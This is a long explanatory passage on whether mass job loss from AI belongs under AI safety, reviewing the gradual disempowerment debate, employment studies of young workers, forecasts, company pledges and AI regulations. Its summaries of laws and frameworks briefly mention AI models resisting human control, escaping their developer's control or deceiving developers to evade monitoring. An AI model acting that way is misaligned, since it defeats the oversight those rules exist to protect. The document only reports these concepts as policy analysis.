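Tom Davidson doubts the economic step. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that people may stop earning wages but notes that some will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects a few people to gain power rather than humans to lose it altogether. The heads of a few governments and companies would have AI advisers to warn them, and he sees no convincing reason for them to compete so fiercely that they lose control too. He guesses that everyone losing power after researchers have solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

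This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for the clerks. A bookkeeper with few savings loses her bargaining power whether the winners are machines or shareholders, and Davidson finds the argument about losing control much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power. Living only on investments is also risky, because it depends entirely on a state that will protect them, whereas someone with both wages and savings can survive the loss of either.

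Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret that loss. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who uses the same example as a warning, because the aristocrats started with most of the wealth and still lost power. Both uses of the example are fair, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, so Barnett's comparison depends on whether AI systems would have interests that matter as those people's did.

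Other critics doubt that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the ways societies push back. He expects serious conflict, which might begin before the technology arrives because people react to what they believe is coming. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct help to those who lose their jobs.

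Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as officials rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out. Whether resistance would work may depend on timing, because people have the strongest motive to resist after AI replaces them, when they have less leverage than before.

Each step in the argument is plausible, but the evidence for the later steps is mainly historical analogy. The argument is also about replacing people in nearly every kind of work. Dismissing 10,000 clerks would not make a government indifferent to its voters. So even someone who accepts the argument has reason to watch the labour market as a whole, but not to call each round of layoffs a safety failure.

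### Can a safety team do anything about it?

Some people would exclude job loss from safety for practical reasons. Safety work finds a hazard in a system and removes it. Job loss comes from thousands of decisions by firms that use many different systems, so nobody can trace it to one model or prevent it by changing one. If a company withdrew its AI accountant, offices would buy a rival product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes structural risks as complex problems that may need broad political discussion and are unlikely to have a single technical solution.

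This is true, but the same reasoning would also exclude problems that most safety researchers want to keep. For example, one company can't end a race to build dangerous AI by leaving it, which is the problem Amodei's proposals for pacing are meant to address. Companies and governments may have to act together on a problem that one company can't solve alone, but that doesn't mean the problem belongs to another field.

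*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise based on what safety engineers can assess. It proposes adding psychological harm to the traditional list of physical harms, but not systemic harm, which it defines as damage to whole communities or social structures. Systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics and culture, so testers can't find them by studying a model's outputs. Psychological harm is easier to assess because researchers have data on mental health and tools for measuring distress. Including it also has a precedent in social media regulation, since Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

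To show that their proposal is workable, they draw a "bow-tie diagram", a standard tool in safety engineering. The diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add barriers on both sides, such as more testing before release.

Applying the same method to the clerks shows the concern. The central event is the dismissal of 10,000 people. Its causes include the AI accountant's abilities, wages, interest rates, competition between offices and the judgement of several thousand managers. The maker's engineers control only the first of these, and the only barrier they could add is to make the product worse.

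On this view, "safe AI" avoids physical and psychological harm, while "ethical AI" also avoids economic, social and political harm, so job loss would fall under ethics.

However, Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm very broadly. Their definition covers emotional or mental suffering or distress, including sadness and anger, and a clerk who has just lost her job is likely to feel both. In one of their examples, an automated assistant called Dora telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, doctors and nurses may see only the difficult ones and burn out faster. Fearnley and colleagues count this burnout as relevant to safety, even though Dora would cause it by doing part of the staff's work well. That makes it hard to exclude the clerk's distress.

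They could answer that a hospital can trace burnout to Dora, while nobody can trace a national rise in unemployment to one product. That is reasonable, but it makes their line depend on what engineers can trace rather than on the kind of harm, so the line can move. Environmental damage was also once outside safety assessments, and engineers brought it in by working with other experts.

### Is it a matter for the welfare state?

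Job loss from AI also brings gains, unlike a chemical leak. The AI accountant does the books more cheaply, which increases total wealth. If the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, the remaining question is how to distribute that wealth, which countries settle through taxes and benefits rather than safety tests.

In the *Argument* article *AI could destroy the labor market*, Bruenig (2026) separates AI's direct effects from its effects on the distribution of income and wealth. Direct effects include tools that help students cheat and AI companions that displace friends. Each may need its own remedy, and nobody can predict them all. Bruenig thinks governments already know how to handle the effects on distribution, and that "boring, well-established" social democratic policies will work perfectly well. Jacobin's *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State*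 (2023) similarly argued that moving workers between jobs can be a disaster in a society without a strong welfare state and policies that favour workers.

This view is appealing because a government wouldn't have to forecast anything. A clerk needs the same rent money whether she lost her job to software or to a recession.

But money may not replace everything she lost. Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, said at an event that a safety net "cannot replace a lack of decently paid jobs" because people who can work want to contribute, according to Harvard's Ash Center. He would use part of welfare spending to subsidise wages. Bruenig himself cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and only 17% favoured direct income support.

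*What is Work For?* (2026) cites research suggesting that workers exposed to automation turn to populist parties partly because they lose status, and that cash may not make up for this loss. The paper's own survey results don't fully fit this explanation, since workers classed as "Status-Driven" were the least likely to expect AI to harm their country's politics and "Transactional" workers were the most likely. But people may not know how they would feel about losing a job until they lose it.

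In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue from the right that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. They dispute Bruenig's claim that the familiar policies work, but don't suggest that AI engineers should take over.

Bruenig is most convincing about moderate job loss in a country that already has a working welfare state. If AI replaced most workers, the worry about people depending on the state's goodwill would apply to his solution too. Even a government that knows how to help the clerks could decide not to.

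### Who gets to decide?

Hall objects to AI companies designing the remedy for job loss. A settlement about work and wealth binds everyone, so the people affected should help make it. The companies are responsible for much of the disruption and want to keep their position afterwards. Hall compares their policy proposals to a settlement offer from one side in a negotiation that hasn't begun. He notes that the New Deal came out of pressure from strikes and popular movements.

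This shows that the companies should not settle the matter alone, but not that job loss falls outside safety. AI companies also lack the authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe the rest of the world should accept, yet catastrophe is still a safety issue. Hall's history is also hard to reconcile with the argument about disempowerment. Strikes worked because employers needed the strikers, and if workers wait until AI has replaced them, they will have much less to bargain with.

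Critics on the left take job loss and worker power very seriously, but they have a different complaint, that "safety" is too narrow a term for these issues. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, warns that the term turns questions of power and ownership into administrative ones. Activists who want to challenge who profits from AI, and at whose expense, may then be able to demand only more audits.

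Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, takes his example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from "lawless violence" by white mobs. According to Murakawa, this made violence by the state seem acceptable as long as it was lawful. The goal shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and the modernised police later helped fill America's prisons.

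Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, similarly fears that the label will give harmful AI a "veneer" of safety. One of his examples is software that sets poor wages for gig workers to raise a platform's profits. An auditor could find nothing wrong with how the software runs. Vallor and Luger (2023), in *A shrinking path to safety*, ask, as Lazar and Nelson do, who decides which harms count, and whether people would trade justice for safety. They recall that engineers once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died at higher rates as a result.

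Murakawa's history is a warning by analogy, and it can't show that the word "safety" would have the same effect on labour policy. Safety law has sometimes given workers power, such as the right of employees in the United States to ask the government to inspect a dangerous workplace. But Chen identifies a real risk in counting job loss as a safety problem. An AI company could publish an annual report on displaced clerks and pass an audit of the report without changing who gains from displacing them.

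### What depends on the word

Describing what each side wants without using the word "safety" shows how much of this dispute is verbal. Suppose Bruenig and a supporter of the broad definition both want the government to support the clerks and the company to publish what it knows about displacement. They would then disagree about little except whether to call this AI safety or social policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, which would be possible here under either name.

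Other disagreements remain, because people have different ideas of what is wrong with mass job loss. Those ideas determine who would have to act.

| What is wrong with mass job loss | Who would have to act | Possible tools |
|---|---|---|
| People lose income | Governments | Taxes and benefits |
| People lose status and useful work | Governments and employers | Wage subsidies, limits on automation |
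| People permanently lose bargaining power | Governments acting together, with AI companies | Measures of human influence, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own or decide |
| A few owners control the technology | Workers and voters | Collective bargaining, regulation, changes in ownership |
| It takes governments by surprise | AI companies | Usage data and early warnings |

In 2026 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, sorted policies for AI and work into "brakes" that buy time by limiting automation, "steers" that influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. Almost none of these policies involves changing a model. Brakes come closest to what people in AI safety already propose, since slowing AI development would also buy time. AI companies can't run unemployment insurance, which is the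 job of benefits offices that have no power to slow the release of a new model.

The definition of "safety" has practical effects when it determines what somebody's job covers. The White House accord asks outside auditors to check how companies monitor their models. If job loss counted as a safety problem under the accord, an auditor of an AI accountant would need figures on its customers' staff and probably a labour economist's help. She would also need to know what to do if the product had no faults but was about to replace 10,000 people. She could publish a warning, ask for a slower release or refuse to approve it, and each would require a different kind of authority.

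## How much work has AI displaced, and what is forecast?

Nobody can look up how many jobs AI has taken. Labour statistics record whether people have work, but an employer who stops replacing bookkeepers who leave doesn't have to say why. Economists therefore estimate the effect by checking whether occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They call an occupation exposed if current AI can do many of its tasks, as it can for translators.

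Employment in occupations exposed to AI is not shrinking overall, which suggests that AI is not displacing workers on a large scale. The losses researchers find are among people at the start of their careers, and most come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

### Young workers in the United States

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for American employers. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using other researchers' ratings of how well a language model could do each occupation's tasks.

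They found no widespread job displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it rose by about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19% comes from comparing those two changes. Suppose 100 young people worked in exposed jobs and another 100 in less exposed jobs in November 2022. By June 2026, 89 worked in the exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also have had 110 workers, so the shortfall is 21, or 19% of 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job.

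The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. (The first version of the study, in August 2025, headlined a figure of 13%, but its authors had adjusted that one for changes at each firm. Anyone who compares 13% with 19% will think the gap grew faster than it did.)

Several details suggest that AI plays a part. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI. Where users mostly get its help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

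Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. For example, a new bookkeeper knows the rules for recording an invoice, but one with twenty years' experience also knows which client always pays late and which figures look wrong.

### The same question in other countries

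*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in permanent contracts. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and financial analysts.

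However, the number of young people leaving also fell. In the most exposed occupations, 23% fewer permanent contracts ended, compared with 6% fewer in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

Swedish researchers used official records covering the country's entire workforce up to June 2025. According to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5% compared with less exposed occupations at the same employer. Comparing jobs at the same employer is useful because a struggling firm would tend to cut both kinds. The researchers attributed most of the overall fall in job advertisements to a weaker economy rather than to AI.

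Statistics Canada was more sceptical. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency's researchers used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64, going back to 2006, and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or pushed more people out of their jobs. Hiring of young people fell, but it fell further in the jobs that AI should affect least.

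| Country | Age | What researchers measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France | 21–29 | Change in permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada | 15–29 | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 and six months before August 2026 | 3.2%, then 3.0% | 4.0%, then 3.3% |

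In relative terms, Canadian employers cut their hiring rate for young people by about 18% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and by about 6% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. This is the reverse of the French result, and differences in method probably don't explain all of the difference. The age range may explain some of it. The 15-to-29 group includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, so a problem specific to new graduates would be harder to see.

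Other Canadian research is less reassuring. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, although workers in both groups have left or lost jobs at fairly similar rates. But AI alone can't explain a trend that began in 2019, because ChatGPT came out three years later.

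### How hiring can fall while employment stays flat

Separating hiring from headcount resolves some of the apparent disagreement. Suppose an accounting group employs 1,000 clerks. In an ordinary year, 100 leave and the group hires 100 replacements, so its headcount stays at 1,000.

Then the group buys an AI accountant and cuts its hiring of clerks by 28%, to 72, the same fall as in the most exposed French occupations. Its own clerks see that other offices have stopped hiring too, so they stay in their jobs, and departures fall by 23%, to 77. At the end of the year the group employs 995 clerks. An economist could easily mistake that half-percent fall for noise, but 28 people who would have got a job there in an ordinary year did not get one.

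Young people bear most of this. Everyone aged 22 to 25 ages out of that group within four years, so only new hires can keep it full. If the accounting group stopped hiring and lost a tenth of its clerks each year, it would still have about two thirds of its original staff after four years, but none of the clerks it had hired at 22 to 25 would still be in that age range.

The American figures work in a similar way. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Those jobs fell by 11%, which took about 6 percentage points off the group's total employment. Growth in other jobs added back about 4 points, so the total fell by only 2%. Since this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, even a large fall in its employment barely changes the overall figure.

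Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap came from weaker hiring or more departures. Separation rates, which count quits and dismissals, fell for young workers in both the most and the least exposed jobs, and fell at least as much in the most exposed. One would expect the opposite if firms were replacing existing staff. In Canada, *The Weakest Link*, a study of young people's job prospects, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and puts the unemployment rate of 15- to 19-year-olds above 20% by mid-2026. These figures describe the whole Canadian youth job market, and AI may have had little to do with them.

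Some layoffs have been linked to AI. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, says the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California. Still, offices that keep their clerks but don't replace those who leave would be a closer picture of what has usually happened so far than the invented case of 10,000 dismissed clerks.

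### Is AI really the cause?

The timing of ChatGPT's release makes it hard for economists to isolate AI's effect on jobs. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and many office workers had started working from home. Any of these could have hurt young applicants for office jobs even without AI.

Most of the fall in the hiring rate for Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding came before ChatGPT existed. The rate was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2026. The decline since 2022 is therefore easy to misread as a clear effect of AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, told CityNews that people often mistake firms correcting their staffing for an effect of AI. He also listed American tariffs and changes in immigration among the things that make AI's part hard to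 separate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjustment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
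| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All of these together | 8 points |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. Adjusting for them hardly changed it, and it kept growing long after rates had peaked. Removing technology firms and computer occupations from the sample didn't eliminate it either.

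Remote work is a more contentious explanation. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that can be done from home are often also jobs that AI can do, so researchers who look only at AI may mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Remote work may reduce hiring of beginners because they are harder to train from a distance.

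Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a 15-point gap. Their data come from one payroll company but run to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's data include far more records but stop in 2025. Both results could be right if AI's effect has grown recently.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the gap. After all the adjustments, 8 points remain, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero. The payroll data can't show whether graduates are having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI or because AI does the kind of work people learn at university. If the second explanation is right, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

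The starting point and the sample also raise doubts. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is bigger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They say they have not measured how much of the gap AI caused.

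AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations. Studies in several countries, using different kinds of data, find this pattern, and it is strongest where people hand whole tasks to AI. But the 19% figure is a gap between two groups of workers, and AI may have caused much less than the full gap.

### Call centres

Call centres should show AI's effect on jobs early, because chatbots compete with the people who answer customers' questions. In Sweden, the fall in young people's employment was especially clear in customer service and software development, AlphaGalileo reports. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists customer service among the AI-exposed occupations where employment fell for young workers but stayed fairly stable or grew for older ones.

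In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg describes employment in overseas call centres that serve American companies as still "skyrocketing". The United States may still be losing call-centre jobs, especially if companies are still moving work overseas to save money. Chatbots may have replaced some American agents, and workers abroad may have replaced others.

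### The economy as a whole

Firms that replace many workers with AI and still produce as much should have much higher output per hour of work. But output per hour can also rise because AI helps people work faster in jobs they keep, so a rise alone wouldn't show that anyone had lost work.

Labour's share of income, the part that workers receive as pay and benefits, is poor evidence of how many people AI has displaced. It should fall if AI moves income from workers to owners, but it can also fall without anybody losing a job, because profits grow faster than wages. In the United States it had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT. The figure still matters for the argument about bargaining power.

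According to DG Trésor, the total effect is hard to find because AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also increase demand for labour by making other workers more productive. Researchers could not yet tell which effect was larger, because few firms had adopted AI seriously and not enough time had passed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an earlier Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not AI could do the work.

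### What people forecast

Amodei made the most famous forecast in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

His five years run until May 2030, so he could still be right. He was right to single out beginners, as employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen. But the fall so far is about 11%, far less than the half he forecast, and overall employment has grown.

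Extending the American trend gives a rough check on Amodei's forecast. The gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Fortune (2026) reports a faster rate, about half a percentage point a month, which would bring it to a little over 40%. Even that would be a gap relative to other young workers, not the share of jobs lost. Amodei's forecast therefore needs the trend to speed up considerably. He expects it to because he thinks AI itself is improving much faster, so his forecast depends on future AI and gets only modest support from the jobs figures.

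Anthropic also published three economic scenarios in September 2026. Scenarios describe what would follow from different assumptions, so a company can take mass job loss seriously in one without predicting it. This makes scenarios useful for planning but hard to prove wrong.

Some economists expect far less job loss. BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026) reports that economists at the Canadian bank TD consider widespread job losses unlikely and expect gradual change. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is the best-known sceptic. Fortune says his models produce far lower productivity estimates than Brynjolfsson's.

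In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu estimated what share of the economy's tasks AI could profitably take over within ten years, and multiplied it by the average saving on each task. Both numbers were small, so he predicted a total productivity gain of less than 1% over the decade. The share of tasks is the weak point in his estimate because he based it on what AI could do at the time. AI now writes most of the software at the companies that develop it.

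A small gain in productivity also wouldn't guarantee small job losses. Acemoglu has long warned about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace a worker but saves the employer very little. An example is a phone menu that replaces a receptionist but frustrates callers. Such automation would eliminate jobs while creating little wealth to compensate the people who lost them.

In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined leading economists and AI researchers in signing "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, describes it as a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. Their signatures show that concern about AI's effect on the economy has spread well beyond the companies that sell it. But readers can infer little from them about how many jobs the signers expect to disappear. Someone who expects mass unemployment by 2030 could sign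 a call to prepare, and so could someone who expects twenty years of slow change and thinks schools and benefits offices need a head start.

### Why calm figures may not last

The evidence is strong enough to show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. It is much less useful for predicting what comes next, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to say whether the gap will keep growing, stop growing or reverse.

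The way firms cut jobs puts some limit on how fast employment can fall. If a tenth of its staff leave each year, a firm that replaces nobody takes between six and seven years to halve its workforce. A hiring freeze can shut out a generation of beginners, but it can't produce mass unemployment in a year or two. For that, firms would have to dismiss people in large numbers, which would raise separation rates, and in the American data those rates had fallen. Separation rates are probably a better warning sign of a sudden collapse than the 19% gap.

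Separation rates might give very little warning of displacement by AI. Imas and Shukla's account of jobs as bundles of tasks implies that an office may keep its clerks as long as AI leaves a few of their tasks undone. Suppose an AI accountant can do nine tenths of a clerk's work, but someone still has to phone clients about missing receipts. The office keeps its clerks, and employment figures show no job losses. When the next version can also make the calls, the office may no longer need the clerks, and an economist could not have seen from the earlier figures that this change was close.

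The figures are also slightly old for a technology that changes this quickly. The French data end in March 2026, the American data in June and the Canadian data in August. If Amodei is right that progress sped up sharply from about that summer, employers have hardly begun to respond to the systems that worry him most.

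## What are companies and governments doing about job loss?

Help for displaced workers takes years to set up, so companies and governments have to start before employment figures show how much help people will need. So far, the companies have mostly paid for research and training, and written proposals for governments to carry out. Governments have made AI safety rules that barely address employment, and most plans for displaced workers have not been put into effect.

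### What the companies offer

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that places economic disruption among the main dangers of powerful AI. He wanted AI companies to publish data on how people use their models, and to steer business customers towards doing more with their existing staff. He also thought companies made rich by AI might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer had economic value. He and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

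In his June essay, Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous", but warns that it may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he expects many people would need long-term income support, perhaps a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) describes this as a call for governments to tax AI companies, which slightly overstates his position, because he was writing about what might become necessary. In the Economic Policy Framework it released alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) lists the same taxes as candidates but declines to endorse any of them yet.

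In the summary published with Amodei's essay, the company promised $200 million of its own money for research, including large trials of policies that might help workers, and $150 million for fellowships in which people early in their careers help American communities benefit from AI. If American unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, about 8.5 million more people would be looking for work, and the combined $350 million would come to about $41 for each of them. The money couldn't replace their wages, but it could still be very useful for finding out which policies work.

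Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which tracks AI use across occupations using records of what people ask Claude to do. The index can't show whether an employer that used Claude then laid anyone off. Anthropic accepts that one company's data is incomplete, and wants governments to require AI companies, itself included, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces.

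Other large companies have focused more on training. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and build a platform to match them with employers. Microsoft promised schools, colleges and non-profits $4 billion in cash and its own technology over five years. Google pledged $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities and non-profits. These sums are a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that gives away its own software can value the gift at its own prices, and every student who learns to use the software is a potential customer.

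Training may also miss the main problem if employers aren't hiring. According to research Anthropic cites, traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised people's incomes significantly. Those courses work because they lead to employers who are hiring. A certificate in using AI won't help a young bookkeeper much if nearby offices have stopped recruiting.

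In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg responded to the problem of job loss by writing that Meta would give people a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work and leave everyone living on a dole. The distinction may not hold in practice, because a personal assistant that does its owner's accounts also takes work from a bookkeeper.

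### The dispute over OpenAI's research

Governments can use company research only if companies publish bad news as well as good. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in September, told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

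OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesman said the company had hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and had broadened its economic research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world and people would expect it to take responsibility for the results.

Kwon's reply doesn't really contradict the staff account. A company that feels responsible for a problem might sincerely prefer to have a solution before speaking publicly, but a government trying to prepare needs to hear about the problem earlier. OpenAI has, however, released some results that would worry an office worker. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a test that compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and found that the best models were approaching the quality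 of the professionals' work. But GDPval measures what AI can do, and the dispute is mainly about research on how AI affects people's jobs.

Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's publications what the company chose not to write. Its proposals for the economy, published in April 2026, include a public wealth fund and trials of a shorter working week, so it is willing to discuss disruption. But it is easier for a company to propose a remedy than to release figures that might show its product causing the harm. This is a good reason for reporting duties that don't depend on any company's goodwill.

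### What the safety frameworks cover

None of the published frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described here makes job loss a reason to hold back a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to come closest to covering job loss, but it doesn't track job loss as a danger. The April 2025 version counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Job loss could reach that sum. If 4 million bookkeepers earning $50,000 a year lost their jobs, they would lose $200 billion in wages annually. But OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm would also be immediate or irreversible, and unemployment usually builds slowly and leaves governments time to respond. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

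Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment could object that mass job loss might meet OpenAI's criterion of irreversible harm, because people could lose their bargaining power for good. OpenAI would still have to find a way to measure the danger in a single model, which is another of its criteria.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar list but adds large-scale manipulation and models that might resist human control. Anthropic's policy has focused on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research.

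AI companies do test whether AI can replace one kind of worker. In 2025, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic was worried that such a model could make AI progress much faster than people could manage, not that researchers would lose their jobs. Still, the threshold shows that an AI company can define the replacement of an occupation precisely enough to test for it. A company could run a similar test for bookkeepers and publish the result as a warning, even if it released the model anyway.

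### What the rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition doesn't cover wages lost through layoffs, however large the total. If 10,000 clerks earning $50,000 a year were out of work for two years, they would lose $1 billion in wages, but the law's financial threshold counts only property damage from a single incident.

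European rules leave more room to treat job loss as a safety risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to society as a whole, and the code's examples include economic security. A company could study mass job loss under the code, but it has no specific duty to do so. It could also argue that this part of the law is about the most advanced models, while job loss comes just as much from ordinary business software. Meta refused to sign the code. The EU began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, so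 there has been little time to see how officials interpret it.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which is closer to California's approach. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill text released by that office defines critical incidents as theft of or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

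The White House accord of September 2026 is the newest of these documents and the least binding. The "super intelligence" in its public name is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The text the companies signed is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (roughly, "How to avoid unequal gains and risks in the age of AI"), a commentary by Wang and Wu (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, criticizes the accord for leaving out employment and income distribution.

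The terms of the accord, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full, support these claims. But the companies could add employment later, because they promise to monitor their models in "areas like" cybersecurity, which leaves the list of threats open, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The decision would be theirs, however. Wheeler (2026) makes a similar objection to the whole arrangement in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

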